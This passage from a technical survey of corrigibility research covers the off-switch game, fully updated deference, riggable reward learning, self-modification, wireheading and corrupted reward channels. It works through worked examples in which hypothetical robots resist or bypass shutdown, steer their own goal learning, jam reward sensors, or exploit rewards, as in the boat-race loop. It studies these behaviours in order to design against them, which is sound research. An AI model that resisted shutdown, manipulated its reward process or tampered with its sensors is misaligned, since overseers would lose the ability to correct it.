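The robot has this incentive even when it is nearly sure that the action is good. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, illustrates this with a hotel booking, an example adapted from Russell. If the booking's value is equally likely to be anything from −40 to 60, booking at once is worth 10 and asking first is worth 18. If the range is −10 to 90, the robot is 90% sure that its owner wants the hotel, but asking first is still worth slightly more than booking at once (40.5 compared with 40).

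Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare their theorem to the classic result that free information never hurts a single decision-maker, a version of which I. J. Good proved in 1967. For an agent that maximises expected utility and updates by Bayes' rule,

Σ P(E) max E[value of option | E] ≥ max E[value of option], summing over the possible pieces of evidence E

The left side is the value of choosing after seeing the evidence, and the right side is the value of choosing now. In the off-switch game the evidence is the human's decision, which reveals whether U is positive or negative.

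This depends on her decision being connected to U. If lightning strikes the switch at random, so that the action goes ahead with probability p regardless of U, then waiting is worth p × E[U], which is never more than the better of acting and switching off. With p = ½, waiting in the example is worth 3.5 and acting is worth 7. A robot that treats its owner's decision as unrelated to U therefore has no reason to protect the switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues relate this to earlier work by Nate Soares and others, who added a shutdown button to a given utility function and could at best make the robot indifferent between disabling the button and switching itself off.

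### A human who makes mistakes

Suppose the human makes the wrong decision with probability e, whether the action is good or bad. Waiting is then worth

0.9 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.1 × e × 20 = 9 − 11e

Acting is still worth 7, so the robot stops deferring once e exceeds 2/11, or about 18%.

A robot that is certain of U has no such margin. If it knows that the action is worth 10, waiting yields 10π and acting yields 10, so any chance of a mistaken veto makes waiting worse. If it knows that the action is worth −20, any chance of a mistaken approval makes waiting worse than switching itself off. With a perfectly rational human, waiting ties with the best alternative in both cases. More generally, if the robot is certain of U, waiting is optimal only if the human is rational (Corollary 1).

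Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate the problem with an autonomous car that takes an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car has little doubt about what it should do, and a toddler is a poor judge of its driving, so showing the child an off switch would be irresponsible. The example is a good defence of a robot that sometimes doesn't defer. It also shows that the car decides when to stop deferring, using its own estimate of its passenger's competence.

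Real people tend to make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. The Boltzmann model captures this. With two options worth U and 0, it becomes

π(U) = 1 / (1 + exp(−βU))

The original paper uses β for the reciprocal of the β used here. In the example, the robot defers if β is above about 0.134. At that value, the human wrongly stops the good action 21% of the time but wrongly allows the bad one, which matters twice as much, only 6% of the time.

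Theorem 2 gives a formula for the incentive when the robot's belief about U is a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ:

Δ = σ² E[π′(U)] − |μ| P(C)

C is the event that the human overrules what the robot would have done by itself. The first term is the gain from her decisions being connected to U. It contains π′, the rate at which she becomes more likely to allow an action as its value rises. The second term is what the robot would lose on average if she overruled it at random. The proof applies a standard identity for normal distributions, E[U f(U)] = μE[f(U)] + σ²E[f′(U)], with f = π.

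For a rational human, π jumps from 0 to 1 at U = 0, and E[π′(U)] is the height of the bell curve at that point. With μ = 10, the robot's incentive to wait grows with its uncertainty, from 0.04 when σ = 5 to 0.83 when σ = 10 and 3.96 when σ = 20.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested how uncertain the robot should be, using a version of the game where it first gets a noisy reading of the human's preference. The robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the true uncertainty. If it distrusted the reading more than it should, it deferred more readily but earned less reward, and the loss grew with the number of actions it could propose. A robot that ignores everything it knows about the human will always ask for approval, but it has no good way to choose what to propose.

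### Any belief and any kind of error

Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, objected that bell curves and Boltzmann errors are often unnatural assumptions. They showed that the robot's best choice depends on only five numbers, whatever its belief and however the human errs:

- p, the probability that the action is good;
- G, its average value if it is good;
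- L, the average loss if it is bad;
- v, the probability that the human vetoes a good action;
- w, the probability that she allows a bad one.

Once a misprint in their theorem is put right, acting beats waiting exactly when

p × v × G > (1 − p) × (1 − w) × L

The left side is the good that wrong vetoes destroy, and the right side is the harm that correct vetoes prevent. In the running example this becomes 9v > 2(1 − w), which gives the 2/11 threshold when v and w are equal. Wrongly vetoing good actions affects deference more than wrongly allowing bad ones. The robot stops deferring to a human who blocks every bad action if she also vetoes more than 22% of good ones, but it still defers to a human who allows 90% of bad actions if she never vetoes a good one. Because a robot has no motive to disable a switch that the human rarely uses, its willingness to wait is weak evidence that her oversight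 works.

To get this result, Wängberg and colleagues model a fallible human as a rational one who has her real utility function with some probability and its opposite otherwise. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, find it counterintuitive to model a person as someone who minimises her own utility. The assumption is harmless when there are only two options, since the only possible mistake is to pick the worse one, but with more options it would exaggerate people's errors.

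### Misheard answers and unwanted information

A robot can also misunderstand a perfectly rational owner. Neth's example is a noisy channel that sometimes turns "yes" into "no" and "no" into "yes". For the hotel worth between −10 and 90, if the robot mishears with probability q, asking is worth 40.5 − 41q. Booking at once is still worth 40, so the robot stops asking once q exceeds about 1.2%. The theorem holds for a confident robot, but the gain from waiting is so small that a small chance of error is enough to cancel it.

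Neth's other objection concerns agents that do not value information. Good's theorem covers agents that maximise expected utility, but some decision theories that give extra weight to bad outcomes, or that allow imprecise probabilities, can require an agent to refuse free evidence. Designers might want a robot to be cautious about bad outcomes. Inverse reward design, for instance, used a risk-averse planner to keep its robot out of the lava, but a designer who adds such a planner can no longer rely on the theorem.

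The agent must also be certain that it will update by Bayes' rule. Exact updating is NP-hard in general, so a real agent can only approximate it, and a sensible one would allow for errors. Neth points out that any doubt about updating correctly creates some situation in which the agent should turn down free information. This disproves a universal guarantee but doesn't establish how often such situations would arise. A robot that gains 2 by waiting, as in the running example, should still wait if it has some doubt about its updating.

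### A robot with the wrong model

A more serious problem arises if the robot's belief leaves out the truth. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives an example caused by a single programming error. A robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The risky action is therefore worth either 2 or −50, and only the human knows which. In one robot out of ten, a programmer has typed a plus sign in place of the minus, so the robot calculates that the risky action is worth 2 or 54. Both are more than 1, so it takes the risky action whatever the human recommends. In half of these cases θ is 1 and she loses 50, which lowers her average result across all games by 2.5. The remaining games cannot make up for this because none of them yields more than 2.

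An off switch doesn't help if the robot decides whether to obey it. Suppose the human can order the robot to shut down after it starts the risky action but before any harm occurs. The faulty robot calculates 0 for shutting down and 2 or 54 for continuing, depending on θ, so it continues. It assumes she makes a mistake less than 1% of the time, but it also believes stopping is wrong for either value of θ, so it has to treat her order as one of those mistakes.

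Theorem 1 doesn't apply here because it assumes that the robot has the right belief about U, given what it knows. If the faulty robot had given the minus sign a probability of just 10%, and expected a human error rate of 1%, a single order to shut down would have raised that probability to about 85%, and the robot would have stopped. Carey argues that repairing the robot this way would require the designer to make it uncertain about everything that could matter, and that reasoning over all possible worlds and reward functions is intractable.

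Carey then considers a robot hard-coded to obey. The human recommends the safe action and orders a shutdown if the robot takes the risky one. She gets 1 from each sound robot and 0 from each faulty one, or 0.9 on average. This works only while the robot has to pass through a state where the switch operates, because a faulty robot will go around that state if it can.

A large reward for shutting down makes even robots that work properly shut down, so nothing gets done. Utility indifference instead gives the robot exactly the reward it would have expected from continuing, but the result is fragile. The robot accepts the switch if avoiding it would slightly reduce its reward, but avoids it if there is a little to gain, perhaps because it can use the switch's parts for something else.

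Carey argues that an off switch shouldn't depend on the prior, the reward function and the model of the human all being correct, because people install it for the occasions when everything else has gone wrong. He proposes a small shutdown module, simple enough for engineers to verify, attached to a system that has no incentive to remove it. He thinks such a system is feasible within the assistance-game framework but does not construct one. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had already listed wrong models as a question for future work. Their theorem still explains why a well-informed robot would cooperate with its owner, but it doesn't protect her against the bugs for which she most needs the switch.

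### A robot that has learned enough

A robot with a good model can lose its reason to defer as it learns. In the running example, if the human errs 10% of the time, the robot waits as long as it gives the bad outcome a probability above 1/19, or about 5%. If months of watching the human bring that probability down to 3%, the robot acts without asking.

If the robot is right, this is no loss, since it spares its owner the occasional mistaken veto. MIRI's worry, which it calls the problem of fully updated deference, is about a robot that is wrong. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) explains it with a robot that has partly learned what people want. The robot is sure that they want the universe full of paperclips in their favourite colour, and is unsure only of the colour. When they try to shut it down, it can resist, find out the colour and then make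 the paperclips. It rates this as better than shutting down, because it gets the information and keeps control.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had noticed the gap. In their game the human's decision is the only source of information about U, and they warn that a robot with another source might disable the switch, learn what it needs and then decide for itself. At the original odds, with a 10% chance of the bad outcome, waiting for a human who errs 10% of the time is worth 7.9, while disabling the switch and consulting another source that errs 5% of the time is worth 8.45. Waiting for a perfectly rational human is worth at least as much as consulting any other source, and the two are worth the same if the other source is also perfect.

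Astral Codex Ten published an exchange on this between Russell and Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder. Russell replied that a robot could become certain of such a bad goal only if its prior gave every better one a probability of zero, which no designer should allow. He added that if the robot's final goal differed slightly from the true one, and people got 99.9% of what was possible, they would still be far better off than without its help. He also argued that the plan to "keep observing" is an action, which the robot would propose to the human first unless the plan was sure to be harmless.

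Yudkowsky answered that the robot can stop deferring without being certain. It stops learning when more evidence is no longer worth gathering, and it can foresee this point and protect itself in advance. He expects that any learning rule people now know how to write would leave the robot's average guess far from human values. A perfect rule would produce a robot that did the right thing but still wouldn't let anyone edit the rule.

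According to Astral Codex Ten, the disagreement is about whether the robot can end up with a wrong model that nobody can correct. Russell's point about priors is right as far as it goes, but Carey's typing error is a prior that excludes the truth, and people don't have to be foolish to make such an error. The 99.9% reply measures closeness by results, but a reward that fits everything the robot has seen can still fail in a new environment. However, Yudkowsky's claim about every known learning rule is a prediction that he doesn't prove.

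Later work reads the theorem more narrowly. *The Veto Variable* (2026) argues that an agent that considers its goal settled will treat human intervention as interference. It makes an exception for agents that have well-founded uncertainty and correctly model humans as the source of their objective.

### When the robot knows things the human doesn't

The original game also assumes that the human knows everything relevant that the robot knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption. The robot and the human each see part of the situation, then play as before. Even when the human is rational, the two share one payoff, and each knows the other's policy, the best pair of policies can have the robot bypass the switch.

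In their main example, a user wants to delete some files. Her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system, and only she knows which. The robot obtains code that suits one version or the other, and only the robot knows which. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

| Operating system | Code for 1.0 | Code for 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | +3 | −5 (computer crashes) |
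| 2.0 | −1 (nothing happens) | +5 |

If the robot always waits, the user has to decide without knowing the type of code. Running the code yields −1 on average on version 1.0, so she refuses, and +2 on version 2.0, so she agrees. The pair earns 1 on average. They do better if the robot runs the older code at once and asks only about the newer code. The user then knows that a question means newer code, so she refuses on 1.0 and agrees on 2.0. This earns an average of (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 7/4, and no other pair of policies does as well.

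Garber and colleagues prove that this can't happen if one side's information is redundant, that is, if it adds nothing to what the other side sees. If the robot's information is redundant, some optimal pair has the robot always wait. If the human's is redundant, some optimal pair has the robot never wait. The 2016 theorem is a special case of the first result. The second is worrying because the people most concerned about shutdown have in mind a machine that knows far more than its operators. Such a machine might still not know its operators' preferences, though.

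It would be natural to expect the robot to defer more as the human learns more, but the opposite can happen. In a second version of the example there are three equally likely operating systems and two equally likely types of code:

| Operating system | Code A | Code B |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

If the user sees only the first digit of the version number, the robot should always wait, and she should agree only on version 2.0, for an average payoff of 1. If she sees the full number, the robot should run code A without asking and wait only with code B, which she should refuse on 1.0. This avoids the −5 and keeps every other payoff, for an average of 4/3. Always waiting would average only 7/6, because she would also refuse code A on version 1.0. Because she knows more, she and the robot can divide the decisions better, and the better division leaves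 her fewer to make.

Giving the robot less information can also make it defer less. In another example, a robot that can tell whether a program has few, some or many bugs should ask before fixing them if there are few or some. If it can no longer tell "some" from "many", it should ask only if there are few.

Better communication never lowers the best achievable payoff, but it doesn't always make the robot defer more either. If the robot can describe everything it sees, the human can make every decision without loss. In the file example, she would then approve exactly the code that matches her system and earn 2. But a more limited channel can make the robot defer less than it would with no channel at all. Garber and colleagues construct a game with three possible robot observations in which the robot should always wait if it can send no messages, and can always wait without loss if it has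 three to choose from. With only two messages, it should wait after two of the observations and act without her approval after the third, which can be made arbitrarily common. The best average payoffs are 7.5 with no messages, 9.75 with two and 10.25 with three.

Even when bypassing the switch gives the human the highest payoff, Garber and colleagues note that the payoff function may leave out some of what she cares about, in which case maximising it isn't always in her interest. This brings back the problem of the wrong model, since a robot with private information can have a correct reason to act alone, but its owner could not tell it from a faulty one from the outside. Their examples show that incentives to bypass the switch exist, not that they are common, and Garber and colleagues leave open whether these games resemble real situations. Finding the best pair of policies is also NP-hard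 in general. The odd effects remain even with a simpler human who infers nothing from the robot's decision to wait, and giving her more information can lower the payoff.

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) uses an adapted version of this game, but the agent defers because of how its designers constructed its utilities, not because it is uncertain about human values.

### Costs, signals and several robots

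In all these games, asking doesn't lower the human's utility. If a question lowered it by more than 2 in the running example, the robot would do better to act. *The Oversight Game* (2025) extends the choice to many steps. At each step the AI either acts or asks, and the human either trusts it or checks its proposal. The off-switch game is the special case with one step and a human who always checks. In *The Oversight Game*, the AI learns when to ask from the rewards built into the game, even if it isn't initially uncertain about the human's goal.

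*A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (2026) adds private information on both sides, along with penalties for asking and for checking. In its off-switch case, the AI sees either a reassuring or a worrying sign, and it does best to ask only after the worrying one. If it asked after both, it would incur the asking penalty more often, and the human couldn't tell which sign had prompted the question, so she might stop a good proposal.

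Benavoli and colleagues add a stage in which the robot learns the human's preferences, whereas earlier versions simply gave it a belief about U. The human first sends a message containing some of her preferences. The robot infers her utility function from them, then acts, defers or does nothing. In their example, the robot learns how much butter she likes in a risotto from comparisons between pairs of recipes. It can recover the order of her preferences but not their exact strength. Her discernment is limited, so she chooses almost at random between recipes that are nearly as good as each other. They prove again that, in this setting, a robot refrains from disabling its switch only if it is uncertain about her utility. They also show that she gains nothing by lying, and extend the model to costly messages and to options that she can't rank.

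When there is more than one robot, each has to consider what the others will do. In *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games*, Dable-Heath, Vodenicharski and Bishop (2025) let each of two robots take one of two actions or ask a human for guidance. They call the system corrigible if its only equilibrium is for both robots to ask.

In one case, two robots share the human's payoff and must each take job α or job β. If both take α the payoff is 3, and if both take β it is 2. If they take different jobs, it is 4 or 1, depending on which robot takes which job, and the robots think either arrangement is equally likely to be the better one. Without guidance, both take α and get 3. With guidance from a rational human, they get 4. An irrational human, in this model, chooses the worst available combination, which gives them 1. Both robots therefore ask for guidance if they believe she is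 rational more than two-thirds of the time.

The results are harder to predict when the robots may be in conflict. Dable-Heath and colleagues computed the equilibria for robots that are unsure whether each has a clearly best action or they are in a contest like rock-paper-scissors. At some levels of human rationality, one robot becomes more likely to ask for guidance as the human becomes less rational. A single robot in the original game never does this, because more human errors can only make asking less attractive.

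## Reward learning that the agent can influence

In an assistance game, the human's reward parameter stays fixed, so the robot can learn about it but cannot change it. Many other designs lack this protection. If a programmer defines a robot's goal as whatever its owner says it is, the robot can influence that goal by choosing whom to ask, when to ask and how to phrase the question.

### Dewey's value learner

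Dewey (2011), in *Learning what to value*, described an agent that is unsure which reward function to pursue and weighs the candidates by their probability. A reward function here scores a complete history h, meaning everything the agent does and observes from start to finish. The agent picks the action a with the highest

Σ P(h | past, a) Σ P(R | h) R(h), summing over complete histories h and candidate reward functions R

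The first probability is a prediction about the world. The second, P(R | h), is a rule the designer supplies for assigning a probability to each candidate after each possible history.

*value learners and wireheading*, a post on the forum LessWrong, illustrates the formula with a drone that can deliver a sandwich to a customer at work or at home. The right destination gives a reward of 1, the drone assigns each destination equal probability of being right, and checking reduces the reward by 0.1. Guessing yields 0.5 on average. If the drone checks, the history includes the customer's location, so the right reward function gets probability 1 and the drone receives 0.9. A drone that evaluated the future using its present mixture of goals would have no reason to check, because either destination would score 0.5 whatever the check revealed.

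The agent is willing to learn because it scores each future by the goals it would have in that future. This also lets it cheat by avoiding information that would lower its score. *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015) describes an agent that can bake one cake or kill three people and doesn't know which it is supposed to do. Each cake or death is worth 1 under the matching reward function. If the agent doesn't ask, it stays undecided and kills three people, for a score of 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. If it expects either answer with equal probability, asking is worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2, so it asks. But if it can predict that the answer will be "cake", asking is worth only 1, so it avoids the question and kills three people.

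The fault is in P(R | h), which depends only on answers the agent has already heard and not on what it knows it would hear. Armstrong's first remedy is "conservation of expected ethics", which requires that no action change the *expected* probability of any candidate. Beliefs about facts already work this way. Before a Bayesian agent checks the fridge for milk, the expected value of its later probability that there is milk equals its current probability.

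Requiring only that the average stay the same is too weak. Suppose the agent can make three of one thing or one of the other, but learns which is easier only just before it acts. A reliable informant can tell it that the moral option is the harder one. Cake and death remain equally likely to be right, so the average doesn't change. But hearing this lowers the agent's expected score from 1.5 to 1, so it avoids the informant. Armstrong therefore requires the condition to hold given any fact, including which option is easier.

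### Riggable and uninfluenceable processes

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) developed these ideas into a general theory. In its main example, a child asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and adopts the answer as its goal. The banker reward function, R_B, is easy to satisfy and yields a reward of 10, while the doctor reward function, R_D, yields 1.

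A learning process is *riggable* if the agent can shift its expected result. To test for this, average the candidate reward functions, weighting each by the probability that the agent ends up with it under policy π:

Σ P(h | past, π) Σ P(R | h) R

If this average is the same for every policy, whatever has happened so far, the process is unriggable. A process is *uninfluenceable* if the right reward function depends only on the environment μ, and the agent's history is just evidence about μ:

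P(R | h) = Σ P(R | μ) P(μ | h), summing over possible environments μ

Whether the child's learning process is uninfluenceable, unriggable or riggable depends on what the child believes about its parents. If they are sure to agree, the process is uninfluenceable, because either answer reveals the same fact. If the child knows that its mother will say "banker" and its father "doctor", the process is riggable, because the child chooses a career by choosing a parent. If each parent's answer is an independent coin toss, the process is unriggable, because the expected reward function is half R_B and half R_D whichever parent the child asks. The child can still influence this process, because when the parents would disagree, its choice of parent, rather than any fact about them, determines which career is right.

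Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable. The proof substitutes the second formula into the first. The agent's later belief about μ, averaged over the histories a policy could produce, equals its present belief, so the result does not depend on the policy.

The converse is true in a looser sense. For any unriggable process, Armstrong and colleagues construct an uninfluenceable one, over a larger set of environments, that gives the same average reward function after every history and so the same optimal behaviour. The construction starts from the initial average and adds the shift that each possible answer would cause. In the example of the coin-tossing parents, it starts from ½R_B + ½R_D, adds ½(R_B − R_D) for each parent who would say "banker" and subtracts the same amount for each who would say "doctor". If both would say "banker", the result is 1.5R_B − 0.5R_D. The child hears only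 one answer, and the shift from the other averages zero because the process is unriggable. After the mother says "banker", the expected reward function is therefore R_B, as before.

An unriggable process can still lead to bad behaviour. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent plays chess as white or black, and the agent is supposed to want its own side to win. Before the toss, it can swap the goals so that it will want its opponent to win instead. Each goal still has a probability of ½, so the process is unriggable, but the agent makes the swap because losing on purpose is easier than winning. By the theorem, some uninfluenceable process produces the same behaviour. An uninfluenceable process makes the goal depend on facts outside the agent's control, but the designer still has to choose the right facts.

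### Worse under every candidate

Riggable processes have a stranger defect. Suppose again that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", and that asking the mother lowers the reward by 1 under either reward function.

| | Score under R_B | Score under R_D | What the child ends up with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the father | 10 | 1 | R_D, so 1 |
| Ask the mother | 9 | 0 | R_B, so 9 |

Asking the father is better in both columns, but the child compares 9 with 1 and asks the mother. It would do so for any penalty below 9. The same problem can arise when the answers are uncertain. If the mother says "banker" with probability 0.8 and the father with probability 0.3, her answer is worth 8.2 to the child and his is worth 3.7, before any penalty. The child would accept a penalty of up to 4.5 to ask her, even if she knows no more about careers than he does.

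Armstrong and colleagues prove that an optimal agent never makes such a sacrifice if its learning process is unriggable. Suppose policy A were certain to score higher than the agent's policy B under every candidate. For each candidate, pick a threshold that A always scores above and B always scores below. Because the process is unriggable, the average threshold is the same under both policies. A's value is above that average and B's is below it, so B is not optimal.

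They also prove that any riggable process leads to a sacrifice for *some* assignment of reward functions to its possible results. For example, suppose the first of two actions leads the agent to adopt reward function A, and the second leads it to adopt B. A gives 1 for the first action and 2 for the second, while B gives −1 and 0. The second action is better by 1 under both functions, but the agent takes the first because it then scores 1 under A instead of 0 under B. A riggable agent doesn't always harm itself, since the rewards may happen to be harmless, but the learning rule does nothing to prevent such harm.

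### Learning what it would have been told

Armstrong and colleagues' repair works for any learning process, and they explain it with the example of a reward function written in an envelope. If someone wrote the function an hour ago, an agent told to maximise it has nothing to manipulate. If someone will write it an hour from now, the agent can write its own instead. But if the agent's goal is whatever people *would have* written had they never switched it on, it gains nothing by forging a message, because the forgery is not evidence of what they would have written.

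In general, the designer picks a fixed default policy d. The right reward function in environment μ is the one the agent would have learned there by following d:

P(R | μ) = Σ P(h | d, μ) P(R | h), summing over complete histories h

This depends only on μ, so the new process is uninfluenceable.

They tested the repair on a four-by-three grid. Money one step north of the start gives a reward of 10 under R_B, a stethoscope one step south gives 1 under R_D, and every step subtracts 0.1. The father is one step west of the start and the mother two steps east. An agent that asks neither parent remains uncertain which career is right. The default policy goes to the mother, so the counterfactual agent treats whichever career she would name as the right one. The researchers trained both agents with Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action by trial and error, and repeated each setup 1,000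 times. The table gives the rewards of the learned policies, taking the mother's answer as correct.

| What the parents would say | What the standard agent does | Its reward | Counterfactual agent's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Asks the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Asks nobody and takes the money | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Independent coin tosses | Asks the father, who is nearer | 2.45 | 5.0 |
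| The same answer, equally likely to be either | Asks the father | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the first case, the standard agent can predict the mother's answer, but the answer doesn't count until the agent hears it. In the second, the agent avoids learning. It can predict that both parents would say "doctor", but if it leaves the question undecided, it can count half the value of the money as reward.

The scoring favours the counterfactual agent because it treats the mother's answer as correct, and that agent's default policy is to ask the mother. If the father's answer were correct instead, the standard agent would earn 5.2 in the third case and the counterfactual agent 2.25. The repair keeps the agent from overriding the designer's choice of authority, but it doesn't show that the designer chose correctly.

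The counterfactual method also requires the agent to know what people would have said if it had followed the default policy. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues say in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) that the agent can learn to estimate this if the causes behind people's answers are stable and work the same way in the actual and counterfactual worlds. Even then, the agent may ignore a real correction. If its owner objects to something it would not have done under the default policy, she would not have objected in the counterfactual world, so her objection has no effect on the agent's goal. Armstrong and colleagues concede that a learning process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. An uninfluenceable process requires designers to settle much in advance, including what counts as "asking" and who counts as a "parent", which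 gives up much of the benefit of letting the agent learn as it goes.

### Agents that can edit their own goals

An agent with access to its own code could rewrite its reward function directly instead of influencing the people it learns from. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) examined when an agent would choose to do this in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*. In their example, an agent plays chess by typing moves into a text interface and discovers a bug that lets it set its reward to 1 forever. Whether it uses the bug depends on how it values the future.

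A *hedonistic* agent scores each future step by the reward function it will have at that step. With a maximum reward of 1 per step and γ = 0.9, using the command has a value of 10, the highest possible, so it is optimal. An *ignorant* agent scores the future by its current reward function but assumes that it will keep following its current policy. It is therefore indifferent to self-modification and may damage itself by accident. A *realistic* agent also uses its current reward function but predicts how it would behave after the change. It would stop trying to win if every move earned a reward of 1, so it does not use the command.

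The main theorem is that if the realistic agent's first policy is optimal, every policy it later switches to is also optimal under the original reward function, at least in the situations the agent actually reaches. Switching to a policy that would do worse after some possible observation has a lower expected value than not switching, so an optimal agent never does it. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) had proved a similar result for agents that modify themselves only when they strictly gain from it. Everitt and colleagues show that the agent remains safe even if it breaks ties arbitrarily.

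"Safe" here means faithful to the original reward function. If that function is wrong, the agent will resist its designers' attempts to change it. If the designers meant the function to change as the agent learned, the agent has a reason to stop itself from learning, like the drone that had no reason to check its customer's location. Dewey's agent avoids this by judging its actions by its future goals, but it then has a reason to choose goals that are easy to satisfy.

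In *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2016), the agent still evaluates outcomes by its future goals, but its actions are restricted. It treats the reward signal r as evidence about the true reward function. Without the restriction, it would still have an incentive to tamper with the signal, because it would infer that any state with a high signal has a high true reward. Suppose a chess agent believes that losing is worth −1 with probability ⅔ and +1 with probability ⅓, and that it can also reach a neutral position worth 0. If it loses on purpose and jams its sensor at +1, only the reward function that rewards losing fits the signal. The agent therefore adopts that function and values the loss at 1, which is more than the neutral position is worth.

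The limit compares two predictions of the signal in each state s. B(r | s) is what the agent expects the sensor to show, tampering included. C(r | s) is what an honest sensor would show, given the agent's present beliefs about the true reward function. The agent may take an action only if the two agree in every state it could lead to. With the jammed sensor, B gives +1 a probability of 1 and C gives it ⅓, so the agent may not jam the sensor. For the actions that remain, the value simplifies to

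V(a) = Σ B(s | a) C(R) R(s), summing over states s and candidate reward functions R

The signal disappears because Bayes' rule divides by C(r | s), which cancels B(r | s) when the two are equal. An honest loss is now worth −⅔ + ⅓ = −⅓, so the agent prefers the neutral position. The designer doesn't have to list which actions count as tampering.

In a toy test with 20 states and ten candidate functions, an ordinary reinforcement learner always chose a state that fixed its sensor at its maximum reading of 3. The limited agent recovered accurate prior probabilities for the candidates, and under most settings its permitted actions led only to states where the sensor was accurate.

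The limit has the same weakness as the unriggable chess process, because it constrains only probabilities. If the two candidates were equally likely, a sensor that swapped +1 and −1 would satisfy it, and the agent would learn the opposite of the truth. The agent has no incentive to cause this swap but could do so by accident. The theorem also covers only a single action, and Everitt and Hutter leave open how to construct B and C so that they agree whenever the sensor is accurate.

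### Protecting, ignoring or learning

Everitt and colleagues' 2019 paper compares the main designs in one gridworld, where an agent can push rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The designer wants diamonds, but the initial reward function rewards rocks instead. Passing the user's square corrects the reward function. The agent can also step on two other squares that switch the rewards for rocks and diamonds between +1 and −1.

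| What the agent maximises | Optimal behaviour |
|---|---|
| Whatever reward it will receive | Sets both payments to +1 and collects everything |
| Its current reward function, anticipating changes to it | Avoids the user and the switches, and gathers rocks |
| Its current reward function, planning as if it would never change | Neither avoids the user nor uses the switches, and ends up gathering diamonds |
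| The intended reward function, with the user's input as evidence | Visits the user early, then gathers diamonds |
| The reward function it would have after a default policy of visiting the user | Predicts the correction and gathers diamonds |

An agent's incentives can be derived from a causal diagram, in which arrows show what can affect what. If no chain of arrows leads from one of the agent's actions, through a given variable, to its reward, then the agent provably has no incentive to influence that variable. Such a chain shows only that the agent may have an incentive to do so.

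The second agent is the realistic agent of 2016. The third is indifferent to correction, which works here because the direct route to the goal passes the user, but the agent would not make a detour to be corrected. Its indifference also depends on the reward function being private, so that nothing else in the world responds to it. If others could read the agent's goals, the agent might change its goals to look cooperative.

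The fourth design includes assistance games. Such an agent's only reason to influence the user's input is to make it more informative, but that could include interrogating the user by force. The designer must also supply a model of the user, and some models, such as a Boltzmann model, do not describe input that the agent has corrupted. If the model is wrong, the agent may dismiss a valid correction, as Carey's faulty robot did.

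Everitt and colleagues suggest combining the third design with either of the last two. The agent would learn the intended reward function and plan ahead for what it might turn out to be, but would ignore the possibility of someone changing its learning rule. If the learning went wrong, the user could replace the rule with one that returns the current reward function, and the agent would have no reason to stop her. They leave it to later work to turn these designs into practical algorithms and test them where tampering is possible.

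## Learning from reward signals that may be false

A reward signal can be wrong even if the agent never tampers with it. In 2016 Dario Amodei and Jack Clark trained an agent on a boat-racing game. The agent lost every race but got a high score by circling in a lagoon and hitting the same targets repeatedly.

### True reward and observed reward

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, describe such cases with a *corrupt reward MDP*. Each state s has a true reward between 0 and 1 and a corruption function C_s, which determines what the agent observes there:

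observed reward in s = C_s(true reward in s)

In most states, the corruption function C_s leaves the reward unchanged. But if a household robot short-circuits its reward sensor by standing in the shower, and the sensor then reads 1, C_s turns every true reward in that state into 1. In the boat race, C_s raises the observed reward on the loop, where the true reward is 0. The same model covers software bugs, misread human behaviour and *wireheading*, in which an agent hijacks its own reward channel.

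This kind of corruption is harder to handle than noise. The sensor in the shower reads 1 on every visit, so the agent learns nothing more by returning. By contrast, *Corruption-Tolerant Asynchronous Q-Learning with Near-Optimal Rates* (2025) studies an adversary who can falsify only a minority of the readings for each state and action. If the remaining readings are exact, the agent can recover the true reward by taking the median.

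### Every world has a mirror image

Everitt and colleagues measure an agent by its worst-case regret, the largest regret it could have in any world it might be in. They prove what they call a no-free-lunch theorem, which states that if every true reward function and every corruption function is possible, any agent's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst possible agent.

The proof pairs each world with a mirror image in which every true reward r becomes 1 − r. The mirror image's corruption function, C′_s(x) = C_s(1 − x), undoes this change and then applies the original corruption. The agent therefore observes the same rewards in both worlds and behaves the same way. Its true rewards in the two worlds add up to 1 at every step, so if it earns G over t steps in the original, it earns t − G in the mirror image.

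Let M and m be the most and the least that any policy could earn in the original world. The most that any policy could earn in the mirror image is then t − m, and the agent's regrets are

M − G in the original, and (t − m) − (t − G) = G − m in the mirror image

The two regrets add up to M − m, so at least one of them is (M − m)/2 or more. Since M − m is the largest regret any policy could have in the original world, applying the argument to the world where M − m is largest proves the theorem. For example, if policies can earn anything from 0 to 10 over ten steps and the agent earns 7, its regret is 3 in the original world and 7 in the mirror image.

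This means the household robot is no safer avoiding the shower than standing in it, because if it bakes cakes instead, the reward for cakes may be the corrupt one. Armstrong and Mindermann used the same theorem in their argument about irrational people, where the unknown planner corresponds to the corruption function.

### Few corrupt states, nearly maximal regret

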